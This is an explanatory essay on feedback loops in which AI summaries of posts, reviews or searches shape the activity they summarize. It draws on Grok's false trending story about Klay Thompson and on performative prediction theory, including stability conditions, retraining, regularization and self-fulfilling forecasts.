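# Feedback loops when AI summarizes the signals its own summaries help create

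## What is the loop, and where does it already run?

Many online platforms use language models to summarize what people are posting, reviewing or searching for. The readers are often the same people whose activity is being summarized. Some of them respond with new posts, reviews or searches, which become part of the material for the next summary. This creates a feedback loop, in which the summaries help produce the activity they describe.

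A false news item on X (formerly Twitter) shows most of the parts of the loop. On April 16, 2024, the Golden State Warriors lost a basketball game to the Sacramento Kings, and their guard Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots. A badly missed shot is called a "brick", so fans joked on X that Thompson had been vandalizing houses. At the time, Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was writing the trending stories shown to paying users. Grok turned the jokes into a crime story, which claimed that several people in Sacramento had reported shattered windows, that the authorities were investigating and that nobody was hurt. The story ranked fifth on the trending list, and Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* reproduced it in full.

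Most of Grok's "facts" about Klay Thompson have a counterpart in a joke that fans had been copying and pasting. Downer (2024), in *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal*, printed the joke, a mock victim statement whose narrator is unhurt, has lost a window and names Thompson to the police. Many copies of it could easily look like reports from many witnesses. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) counted the windows and the investigation among the details that Grok made up, which is probably too simple. Thompson's failure to comment and the unclear motive do not appear in the joke and read like stock phrases from crime reporting.

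People then posted about the item itself. Engadget described fans sarcastically "verifying" the story. Sportskeeda collected replies to a basketball account that had shared a copy of the item. One fan insisted that it had really happened, another pasted the victim statement with San Francisco as the setting, and a third reported damage to a roof in Nigeria. Other users pointed out the mistake, but according to Downer the item was still up late the next morning.

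We can only presume that any of these posts changed what Grok wrote next. PC Gamer's *Twitter users have been confusing Elon Musk's Grok AI with fake news* suggested that reposts "seemed to confirm" the story to the AI, but none of the coverage compares successive versions of the summary or counts posts before and after it appeared. A separate Sportskeeda article (2024) reported that satire accounts had started the vandalism joke before Grok's item existed, so counting copies of the joke cannot show which ones the summary caused.

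The presumption is still reasonable. About two weeks later, Musk explained the design to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published the exchange in TheWrap's *Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News*. Grok analyzed posts on X, sometimes tens of thousands for one summary, and did not look at the text of news articles. The summary was meant to update as more information came in. Under that design, mock confirmations would become part of the material for the next version.

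Grok made other errors of this kind in the same month. Nieman Lab relayed a report that X's Explore page had promoted a headline about Iranian missiles striking Tel Aviv on the first day of an updated version of the feature. No such attack had taken place, and The Decoder traced the headline to users' speculation. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse* reported that Grok turned jokes about the eclipse into the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled". Grok also presented as news a joke about New York's mayor sending police into the subway to shoot an earthquake. Summarizing posts once is enough to produce any of these errors, so they show how an error gets into a loop but provide little evidence about whether it would grow there.

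### The basic terms

The *signal* is the activity that a summary describes, such as posts on a topic, reviews of a hotel, or pages on a question. In the *summary loop*, a model summarizes a signal, people react to the summary, and their reactions become part of the signal that the model summarizes next.

The *outside interest* is the part of the signal that would exist if nobody had seen a summary. In Thompson's case, it includes every joke that followed from the game alone. *Feedback strength* is the amount of activity that each unit of activity reported in one round causes in the next. If a summary reporting 1,000 posts leads people to write 200 posts they would not otherwise have written, the feedback strength is 0.2. To measure feedback strength, a platform needs a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users or topics for which it withholds the summary. A holdout could have answered the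 question about the Thompson posts.

A loop may settle at a *stable point*, where the summary leads to the same signal it describes. It may instead go into *runaway*, where each round adds more than the last until something outside the loop stops the growth, such as a shortage of people who have not yet heard the story. *Lock-in* is a state that persists because the loop sustains it, although a different history would have led to a different state. For example, if an early summary of a hotel's reviews happens to mention noise, later guests may listen for noise and write about it. The hotel could then keep a reputation for noise that an equally noisy hotel never acquired.

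### Five steps, and what each can add

One turn of the loop has five steps: activity, selection of a sample, summary, display and reaction.

The activity is rarely an accurate record of what people believe, because it contains sarcasm, copied text and speculation. The people who produce it usually don't expect a machine to read it literally, but some do. The PC Gamer article, for example, ends with a joke sentence about its writer wearing a flowerpot as a hat, offered as something for Grok to summarize.

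A platform first chooses a topic, then chooses the posts that the model reads. X describes the first choice in *Trends Recommendations*, an undated help page that does not mention Grok. Software splits posts into phrases, often the names of people or places. It filters out spam, bots and new accounts with few followers, then counts each phrase over several lengths of time and scores how "trendy" it is. For each user, it combines that score with a measure of how well the trend fits the user's interests, giving the interest measure 50% more weight. Machine-learning models then order the results to maximize engagement. Counting phrases does not distinguish agreement from objection. A post denying that Klay Thompson vandalized anything still contains his name, so on this description many corrections could help keep a false story on the list.

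The second choice can be narrow. Weibo, a leading Chinese social network, summarizes trending hashtags from a sample of "reference posts". *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (2026) reports about nine reference posts per hashtag, out of roughly 270 that the researchers collected for each. These came disproportionately from accounts with many followers and from verified institutions. With nine posts, one or two unusual ones can skew the whole summary. An odd post matters less among Musk's tens of thousands, but a joke that thousands of people have copied still gets into the summary.

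Summarizing a text can easily remove its qualifications. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 70 news articles that expressed no fear but whose three AI summaries all did. Most often, the summaries had condensed claims and weakened hedging, which made a criticism or threat more direct. On immigration, the summarizers introduced fear into calm articles more often than they reduced it in fearful ones (22% against 17%). Overall, though, summaries tended to express less negative emotion than the originals, so summarizing can reduce the emotion in a signal as well as increase it. Either change matters in a loop because readers respond to the wording they see, and many never open the originals.

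Display mostly affects how many people see the summary and how seriously they take it, so it has a large effect on the strength of the feedback, though it adds little error itself. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed people search results on four publicly debated topics, with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle, but position made no such difference to intentions or policy support. Warnings are also part of the display, and they do not always work as intended. X asked readers in fine print to verify Grok's output, and Engadget thought this had backfired because the fans played on it with sarcastic "verification".

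The loop closes when people react to a summary, and that reaction has at least two dimensions. In two experiments on simulated social media, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* found that people who saw an AI summary wrote comments closer in meaning to it but engaged less with the conversation. A summary can therefore make the content of a discussion more like its own while reducing the amount of discussion. A single figure for feedback strength would hide this, so feedback strength has to be measured for something specific, such as the number of posts, their sentiment, or the share that mention bricks.

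### Three versions of the loop

In the simplest version of the loop, the model reads people's reactions to its earlier summaries. The model stays the same and only its input changes. Musk's description of Grok implies this kind of loop, which can repeat as fast as the summary updates. Its errors also disappear quickly. The one about Klay Thompson ends once people stop posting about him and the old posts drop out of the sample.

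A second version of the loop runs through *retrieval*, in which a system fetches documents when it answers a question and gives them to the model to read. In this version, the documents include text derived from the model's own earlier summaries. Engadget copied out Grok's whole item in case X deleted it, so there is now a lasting copy on the web that a search assistant could find, though inside an article that calls it false. Grok's text can also enter the loop without anyone copying it. Users on X often ask Grok in public whether a post is true, enough for Indicator to run a public tracker of the requests, and Grok's replies are themselves posts on X. X lists bots among the accounts it filters out when it detects trends, which may or may not include Grok's own account. In practice this version overlaps with the first, since a person's reaction may quote the summary word for word.

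*Retraining* means fitting the model again on data gathered while its previous version was in use. Only this third version of the loop changes the model. It runs slowly, at the pace of new model releases, and is the hardest to undo. A platform can withdraw a bad summary in a minute, but a model that has learned from the reactions to it keeps what it learned until someone trains it again. Retraining also raises the worry about *collapse*, a loss of variety until a system gives nearly the same answer every time.

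Several versions of the loop can run at once in different components of one product. X uses clicks from users to train the models that rank its trends, and it trains one of them continuously. If a click on a Grok headline counts as a click on the trend, a lurid false headline could train the ranking model to favor similar topics without changing the model that wrote the headline.

### Where the loop runs now

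X began testing Grok's summaries in early April 2024, when they replaced the trending section for paying users, according to Quartz. They were still in place in February 2025, when Columbia Journalism Review credited them with capturing public sentiment but also listed their false stories, including one that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had been ejected from government. By January 2026, Techlife News reported, X was using Grok in its analysis of trending topics and had added similar models to the feed of posts from accounts a user follows. When related models help select, summarize and display posts, a misreading at one step may be less likely to be corrected at the next. The most recent description of the summaries is in a 2026 guide from Everything PR, a public-relations site, which says that trends "often" appear with one, but this is weak evidence for any claim about how many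 trends have one in late 2026.

Weibo's version launched in 2024. That November, it worked only in the mobile app and only for hashtags on which enough users had requested a summary. Readers had to scroll to a folded box and click through to a new page. By May 2025, it was also on the website, as a tab in the search results for a hashtag. Weibo's chief executive, Gaofei Wang, told investors in early 2026 that the company had completed the rollout of its wider AI search product during 2025. In MarketBeat's *Weibo Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, Wang says in Chinese that the product had more than 80 million monthly users in December 2025, but the English interpretation gives 18 million. Weibo as a whole had 567 million. The product now answers follow-up questions, and Weibo's plans for 2026 included stronger search for trending topics and closer coordination between its trending charts and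 its main feed. Both changes would put the summaries, or the topics they cover, in front of more people, so measurements taken when the summaries were in a folded box may understate the loop's current strength.

The loop is slower on review sites. Amazon places an AI summary at the top of a product's review section, Google Maps has launched summaries as well, and TripAdvisor has used them for travel reviews. The summary first reaches people when they decide whether to buy or book, which affects who ends up reviewing. It reaches them again if they return to write a review, which affects what they think is worth mentioning. Outside interest should matter more here than with trending topics, because reviewers have usually stayed at the hotel or used the product and can draw on that experience as well as the summary.

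AI answers in search have the longest loop. They summarize the web pages on a question, which change only when somebody writes or revises one, and most people who read an answer never do. The loop therefore depends on the journalists, marketers and hobbyists who look something up and then publish. Xu and colleagues measured the attitudes of ordinary readers and showed that an answer can change them, but their experiment did not track what those readers went on to write.

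## When does the loop settle, and when does it run away?

The simplest model of a summary loop needs only two numbers, the outside interest *a* and the feedback strength *g*:

*next activity = a + g × current activity*

This illustration does not describe any real platform. It assumes that each summary reports the current activity accurately, that outside interest stays the same, and that every reported post has the same effect on readers. One round is one update of the summary, which might take minutes for a trending topic and months for a hotel.

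Setting one round's activity equal to the next's gives the only level at which activity stays the same, *a*/(1 − *g*). If activity starts anywhere else, each round multiplies its distance from that level by *g*. The distance therefore shrinks toward zero when *g* is between −1 and 1, and not otherwise. The table shows four topics that each start at their outside interest of 100 posts per round.

| Feedback strength | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Long run |
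|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 197 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 190 | 271 | 469 | 686 | 891 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 210 | 331 | 772 | 1,853 | 6,400 | no limit |
| −0.5 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 66 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

At the stable point, the summary accounts for a fraction *g* of the activity. With a feedback strength of 0.5, half of the 200 posts would exist without the summary, but with 0.9 only a tenth of the 1,000 would. Small differences in *g* matter much more near 1, since going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the long-run level to 2,000 posts. The effects of a one-time burst also last longer when *g* is near 1. A burst of 50 joke posts leads to 50 further posts in total when *g* is 0.5, most of them within two or three rounds. When *g* is 0.9, it leads to 450 and takes about seven rounds to fade by half.

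At a feedback strength of 1.1, the loop runs away. The first two rounds look much like those at 0.9, but the increments grow from 110 to 121 instead of shrinking from 90 to 81. In practice, growth has to stop when people run out of attention. Suppose feedback weakens as activity approaches 10,000 posts per round, so that its strength is 1.1 × (1 − activity/10,000). Growth then stops at about 1,510 posts per round. Doubling the outside interest would raise that level by only a quarter, and if outside interest vanished, a topic that had already taken off would stay at about 910. So a runaway loop can also settle at a stable level, but that level depends mainly on the size of the audience and is a poor measure of how interested people were to begin with.

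Feedback can also be negative. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, uses the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which drivers then fill. The number of comments on a social network might behave similarly, since people who saw an AI summary in the experiments engaged less with the conversation. When *g* is −0.5, activity swings alternately too high and too low but soon settles. At −1, it alternates between 100 and 0 forever. Below −1, the swings grow until activity hits zero, and then it alternates between 100 and 0 as well.

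### A threshold can give one topic two futures

Trending lists don't fit the simple model, because a topic is either on the list or off it. Suppose *a* is 100, *g* is 0.5, the platform lists any topic with more than 250 posts, and being listed adds 60 posts per round. An unlisted topic settles at 200 posts, too few to get it listed, while a listed topic settles at (100 + 60)/(1 − 0.5) = 320, enough to keep it listed.

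A single burst of joke posts can then determine the level at which a topic settles. If 40 extra posts lift an unlisted topic from 200 to 240, it falls back through 220 and 210 toward 200. If 60 extra posts lift it to 260, the platform lists it, and activity climbs through 290 and 305 toward 320. The 20 additional jokes in one round lead to a lasting increase of 120 posts per round. This is lock-in, and once activity has settled at 320, reversing it would take a drop of at least 70 posts in one round.

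In this example, only topics with outside interest between 65 and 125 have two stable points. Topics above that range always end up on the list, and topics below it always drop off. Stronger feedback shifts the range. With a *g* of 0.8, even a topic with no outside interest can stay on the list once it gets there, because the boost alone sustains 60/(1 − 0.8) = 300 posts.

A threshold can also leave the loop with no stable point. Suppose that readers who see a listed topic's summary feel less need to post about it, so listing lowers its count by 60 posts per round instead of raising it. With a *g* of 0.5 and an outside interest of 140, the topic would settle at 280 posts if unlisted and 160 if listed. But it would be listed before reaching 280 and removed before reaching 160, so it repeats a cycle of about 263, 211 and 246 posts and spends one round in three on the list. A modest *g* therefore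 does not guarantee that a loop with a threshold will settle.

### When retraining converges

So far the model that writes the summaries has stayed the same. *Performative prediction* is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies models whose deployment changes the data they are later judged or trained on. Its founding paper, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), introduced its central theorem and studied an institution that retrains its model repeatedly. The paper calls a model *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces would return the same model.

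The theorem depends on three quantities. The *sensitivity*, ε, is the most that the data can change per unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure change in the data by the "earth mover's distance", which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if probability were a pile of earth. The other two quantities describe the *loss*, the penalty for errors that training minimizes. *Strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum curvature. If the loss is strongly convex, its graph against the model's parameters is a bowl with one lowest point, and moving away from that point always raises the loss. *Smoothness*, β, is the most that the slope of the bowl can change when the data or the model changes by one unit.

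Retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε < γ/β. Two different starting models produce data that differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much. When the loss has curvature γ, a change in slope moves its lowest point by at most that change divided by γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero over repeated rounds, so all starting models converge to the same one.

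The linear model is a special case of the theorem. If the model predicts a single number and the loss is half the squared error, γ and β both equal 1 and the sensitivity is the absolute value of *g*, so the theorem requires *g* to lie between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of predicting the flips of a coin whose bias shifts with the prediction. The stable point is μ/(1 − ε), which is the same as *a*/(1 − *g*) with μ in place of *a* and ε in place of *g*.

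Retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is not met. Without strong convexity, the best model may lie at the edge of the allowed range and jump to the opposite edge after the slightest change in the data. In one example, retraining alternates between 1 and −1 however weak the model's influence on the data is. This is a concern for summaries because several headlines often fit the same posts almost equally well, and a few new posts could switch the model from one headline to another.

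Thresholds break the sensitivity condition, because a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large change in behavior. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. No prediction is stable, and retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, much like the topic that kept moving on and off the list. Farina and Perdomo point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) that such cutoffs are common, for example when doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is high enough. A trending list also has a cutoff, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

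The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues proved only that retraining gets close to the stable point and stays close, and only when the sensitivity is below half the usual limit. A summary based on nine posts, as on Weibo, could therefore keep changing even in a loop that would settle with unlimited data.

### Outside data help, unless they move

The loop settles more easily when some of the data comes from outside it. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) suppose that a fraction α of the data comes from a source the model cannot influence, while the rest responds to the model. The limit on sensitivity then rises from γ/β to γ/((1 − α)β). If half of the data comes from outside, the responsive half can be up to twice as sensitive before the guarantee of convergence fails.

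But the outside source can change over time, and the stable point moves with it. Lee and Zrnic prove an upper limit on the total extra loss from retraining, and this limit grows the farther the stable point moves. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well when the source changes slowly but can work badly when it changes fast and unpredictably.

In the linear model, suppose outside interest in a topic rises by 10 posts every round. Actual activity then trails the moving stable point by 20 posts if *g* is 0.5, and by 900 if *g* is 0.9. News stories often last only a few days, so a trending topic with strong feedback may never get close to the level at which it would settle.

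If the sensitivity is above the limit, a stable point may still exist, but no efficient method, whether retraining or something cleverer, is likely to find it in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just past the limit, finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. This holds even if the loss is the squared error and people respond linearly. The difficulty comes from having many predictions that affect one another within a bounded range, so it doesn't arise for one topic with one number. It could arise for a platform that ranks thousands of topics competing for the same readers.

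### Strong feedback and shrinkage

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Hardt asks whether retraining can still recover the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, when a platform's influence is large. An example is the quality of a video, as opposed to the extra viewing time it gets from a prominent position. The stable signal corresponds to outside interest, and Hardt's feedback coefficient corresponds to *g*.

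Suppose that the average outcome for a topic is *a* plus *g* times the current prediction. Retraining chooses the new prediction *p* to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on large predictions, (*p* − outcome)² + δ*p*². Setting the derivative to zero gives a new prediction equal to the average outcome divided by 1 + δ:

*next prediction = (a + g × current prediction) / (1 + δ)*

Without a penalty, this is the linear model again. A penalty of δ moves the stable point to *a*/(1 + δ − *g*), and each round multiplies the distance from that point by *g*/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges whenever the absolute value of *g* is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can stabilize any amount of positive feedback. For example, when *a* is 100 and *g* is 1.1, the loop runs away without a penalty but settles at 250 with a penalty of 0.5.

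Machine-learning engineers call this kind of penalty *regularization* and mostly use it to stop models from fitting noise. In Hardt's analysis, it weakens the feedback by shrinking what people react to. A platform could get the same effect by reporting only a fraction 1/(1 + δ) of the activity it measures. This shrinking makes the prediction less accurate. In the example, the prediction is 250 when the actual activity is 375.

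Hardt's derivation holds even when the platform shows some topics far more often than others, because retraining fits each topic separately. But it assumes unlimited data and that every topic keeps appearing. Real platforms may have no record of how people would have responded to something they never saw. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on observed outcomes can undermine convergence to a stable model. A summarizer that reads only a small sample of posts, mostly from large accounts, could have a similar problem.

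Hardt also has a second method, for cases in which only the proportions between topics matter. The predictions for all topics form an arrow with one coordinate per topic. Its direction represents the proportions and its length the overall scale. After each retraining, the platform rescales the arrow to a length of 1, called *normalization*, and deploys the result. The feedback then pushes the next arrow in whatever direction the current one points. Because outside interest always pushes in one fixed direction and the rescaling prevents the feedback from building up, outside interest eventually determines the arrow's direction.

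Hardt proved that this works however strong the feedback is, if the feedback is positive and equal for all topics and the first arrow does not point directly opposite outside interest. If the outside push has length *a*, each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the arrow and outside interest by at most *g*/(*a* + *g*). When feedback is nine times as strong as the outside push, the factor is 0.9. An arrow that starts at a right angle to outside interest then needs about 45 rounds to get within one degree of it. That could be quick for a ranking model that trains continuously, as one of X's does. For a model that a company retrains once a month, it would take almost four years, and people's interests would have changed long before then.

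### Do rankings survive?

From these results, Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives by the stable signal, but not the absolute numbers. If a click is 90% the effect of display and 10% item quality, repeated retraining should eventually settle on a ranking by quality. That would help trending lists, where order matters more than exact counts.

The claim about rankings in the paper's conclusion is too broad, because it fails when feedback differs between topics. Suppose one topic has an outside interest of 10 and a feedback strength of 0.5, while another has an outside interest of 6 and a feedback strength of 0.8. The first settles at 10/0.5 = 20 and the second at 6/0.2 = 30, so the loop converges but reverses their order. Hardt's own formula for uneven feedback allows for this, since it divides each topic's outside interest by that topic's own 1 − *g*, and Hardt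 notes that the result need not line up with the stable signal.

Feedback is probably uneven on most platforms. Anyone can copy a joke about bricks in a few seconds, but fewer people have something to add to a story about bond yields. The closer feedback is to 1, the less unevenness it takes to distort the order. If display accounts for 90% of the clicks on one item and 85% of those on another, the first will stay ahead unless the second is at least 50% better.

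Shrinkage can restore the order. With a δ of 1, the two topics settle at 10/1.5 = 6.7 and 6/1.2 = 5, so the one with more outside interest leads again. Any δ above 0.25 would restore the order here, but a platform can calculate that threshold only if it knows each topic's feedback strength, which takes some effort to estimate. Without those estimates, it could choose a very large δ, which makes the order match outside interest for any fixed set of topics, but then it would almost stop reporting the activity. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that heavy regularization can eliminate the meaningful stable points along with the instability.

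Normalization doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the platform reports a fixed total of 100 units of activity and divides it between the same two topics in proportion to their latest activity. The more interesting topic ends up with about 26% of the total, even if it starts with its fair share of 62.5%. Hardt proves a version of the normalization theorem for feedback that varies, but it assumes that the feedback leaves the direction of outside interest unchanged, which isn't true when two topics have different feedback strengths.

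### Mixtures of real and generated data

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by their own earlier versions. Suppose a fraction λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh text from a fixed, real source. A model that fits this mixture perfectly ends up λ times as far from the real source as its predecessor was. If 90% of the text is generated, the gap halves about every seven rounds and shrinks toward zero. The gap still closes if the share of real text declines over time, as long as the shares from all rounds add up to infinity, as one half, one third, one quarter and so on do.

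If there is no real text, the model in this idealized setting does not change, so it keeps whatever errors it started with. Actual models learn from limited samples and can also lose variety.

Progress is much slower if developers keep all the old data, which they often do. When every round adds the same amount of text to a growing pool and 10% of each addition is real, the gap is proportional to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1. Halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. The old generated text does no further harm beyond diluting each new batch of real text.

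Both calculations are likely to be too optimistic for a social platform, because they require real text from a source that the model does not affect. People who have read the summaries write many of the new posts, so text written entirely by humans can still carry the model's influence. A filter that removes machine-written posts would not remove this part of the feedback.

### What online algorithms guarantee

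The results so far require some limit on how people respond, such as weak or linear feedback. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes this requirement. It studies *online algorithms*, which update a model after every round. The *regret* of such an algorithm is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model it could have used throughout. In a *no-regret* algorithm, the average regret per round falls toward zero. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, has this property when the loss is convex.

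Their theorem is about a mixture of all the models the algorithm has deployed so far, where each prediction comes from one of them picked at random with equal probability. As the number of rounds grows, this mixture becomes stable in the sense that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. The theorem holds however people respond, even if their responses change abruptly at a threshold, and an extended version allows the data to depend on the whole history of deployed models.

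This convergence is weaker than it may seem, because the latest model need not be stable and the activity need not settle. In the example where the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, suppose the algorithm now fits all past data instead of only the latest round. After an initial guess above one half, its predictions run 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching one half, but the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No fixed prediction would have done better against those outcomes on average, so the mixture counts as stable. If the outcome were whether people are posting about a topic, the topic would keep appearing and disappearing while the model looked settled.

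Farina and Perdomo write that their result helps explain why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. By a runaway loop, they mean one in which a developer has to keep updating the model because it no longer fits the data, not one in which activity grows each round. Their proof assumes that the loss is bounded, so it does not cover the linear model at a *g* of 1.1, which grows without limit. If the limits of human attention keep the loss bounded, the theorem applies, but it does not rule out a topic staying at the highest level the audience can sustain.

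Using the mixture also means deploying many models. In the paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. They reduced the number of deployments needed to roughly the model's parameter count times the logarithm of the desired precision. This could be practical for a small ranking model, but not for a language model with billions of parameters. They also found that if the sensitivity is at most γ/β, the platform can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture. Above that limit, it may have to keep choosing among models at random.

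### If the summarizer is never retrained

Many summary loops involve no retraining, and the standard theory is of little use for them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the basic setup has no memory, and people react to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. A model that never changes would then shift the data only once. In a real summary loop, the same model writes a different summary next time because people have reacted to the last one.

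Treating each summary as the "model" is one way to apply the theory. At every update, the summarizer does a kind of retraining: it reads the latest posts and produces the description that fits them best. This works well when the summary is a number, such as a post count or an average rating, and Perdomo and colleagues' theorem then gives the same condition as the linear model. It works less well for text, because a language model doesn't choose its wording by minimizing a known, bowl-shaped loss on the current posts, so there is no γ or β to compare with the sensitivity.

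The other way is to add memory, so that people's response depends on their current state as well as on the model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) do this in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* and find conditions under which retraining still reaches an equilibrium. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) writes the next data as *T*(current data, deployed model), where *T* is a rule for how the population changes. A frozen summarizer is the case where the deployed model stays fixed, and the loop settles if applying *T* repeatedly leads to a stable point.

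Whether the loop settles or runs away depends entirely on *T*, and the usual choice of *T* rules out runaway by assumption. Brown and colleagues have the data move a fixed fraction of the way, each round, toward a distribution that depends only on the model. If the model is frozen, that distribution never changes, so the data always converge to it. The linear model is also a possible *T*, and with a *g* of 1.1 it runs away without any retraining. The guarantee for online algorithms does not rule this out, because it requires low regret, and a frozen model has no reason to have low regret when it does not learn.

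A platform can be sure that such a loop settles only if it knows that any small difference in the posts shrinks by the next round, after the model has summarized them and people have reacted. This is plausible when the summary is an average of many hotel ratings. It is much less plausible when a few more copies of a joke can lead the summarizer to report a police investigation.

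## Can a summary be accurate if publishing it changes what it describes?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy accurately with economic theory and statistics alone. People would read an authoritative forecast and change their behavior, which would make the forecast wrong. The same objection applies to a summary that readers react to.

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey recounts, a formal reply came in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. They asked when a public prediction would still come true, using prices as their case. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). All three concluded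 that at least one prediction comes true once published if the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the prediction.

The proof is short when the prediction is a single share between 0 and 1. Because the actual share also lies between 0 and 1, the actual share minus the published one is at least zero when the published share is 0 and at most zero when it is 1. If this difference changes without jumps as the published share rises from 0 to 1, it must equal zero for some published share, and that share is accurate. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several figures at once.

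Suppose the share of users discussing a topic is 0.3 + 0.5 × the published share. Before publishing anything, the platform measures 0.3. If it publishes 0.3, the share rises to 0.45, which makes the published figure wrong. If it publishes 0.6, the share rises to 0.6. The figure that becomes accurate after publication is twice what the platform measured, and anyone who checked it at the moment of publication would call it false.

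A dated record avoids this problem. "At noon, 30% of users were discussing the trade" stays true whatever happens later. But people mostly read a trending summary to learn what is happening now, and a review summary to learn what their own stay will be like, so they treat both partly as forecasts.

An accurate figure can exist even if a platform would never reach it by repeatedly publishing its latest measurement. If the feedback strength is below −1, for example, the measurements swing more and more widely around that figure.

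The 1954 argument also has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended it to a general model of markets under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public prediction could fail to exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless predictions used only a very narrow class of data.

### A sudden jump can leave no accurate figure

In the first example, no published figure would be accurate if people lost interest once the platform reported that more than half of users were discussing the topic, lowering the actual share by 0.2. Publishing 0.5 would then lead to an actual share of 0.55, while publishing 0.51 would lead to about 0.36. Publishing 0.6, which was accurate before, would lead to 0.4. The platform's best option would be to publish 0.5 and be wrong by 0.05.

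Upward jumps do not cause this problem. If a higher published figure never lowers the actual share, at least one figure will be accurate once published, however abruptly the share rises. This follows from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) uses in place of Brouwer's. The theorem also explains why the trending list in the previous section had two stable points for some topics when listing raised activity, but could have none when listing lowered it.

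The continuity argument does not apply to text, because wording cannot be adjusted as gradually as a number. A platform can move a published share from 0.50 to 0.51, but there is no smooth path from "fans are joking about vandalism" to "police are investigating vandalism". There may therefore be no available headline that is accurate after people have reacted to it.

Randomizing can restore a weaker kind of accuracy. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can efficiently get arbitrarily close to calibration, however abruptly people react, as long as outcomes are bounded. In the example with the jump, the platform could publish 0.5 three times out of four and slightly more than 0.5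 otherwise. The actual share would average 0.5, but each published figure would be off by 0.05 or 0.15.

### Several figures may come true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He illustrated it with a fictional bank in 1932 that fails because a false rumor of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Biggs (2009) notes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers as likely strikebreakers, and workers who could not get union jobs sometimes took the jobs of strikers. The unionists could then cite these cases as proof that they had been right.

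Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on a similar case. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is then

*p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts comes true. A newspaper that publishes a 10% chance of a bank run and one that publishes a 90% chance would both have a perfect record, although the second makes a run nine times as likely.

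This is why accuracy is a weak test of a summary. It can rule out figures that would be wrong once published, but several figures may pass, and choosing among them partly determines what will happen. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. If 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each prove accurate once given, any answer decides something about her future, and her question gives no basis for choosing among them. A platform could make such a choice without noticing, through its first summary of a hotel or a default in its software.

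### Stable models and optimal models

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but a *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce. The two are the same when there is no feedback, but they can differ a lot when there is.

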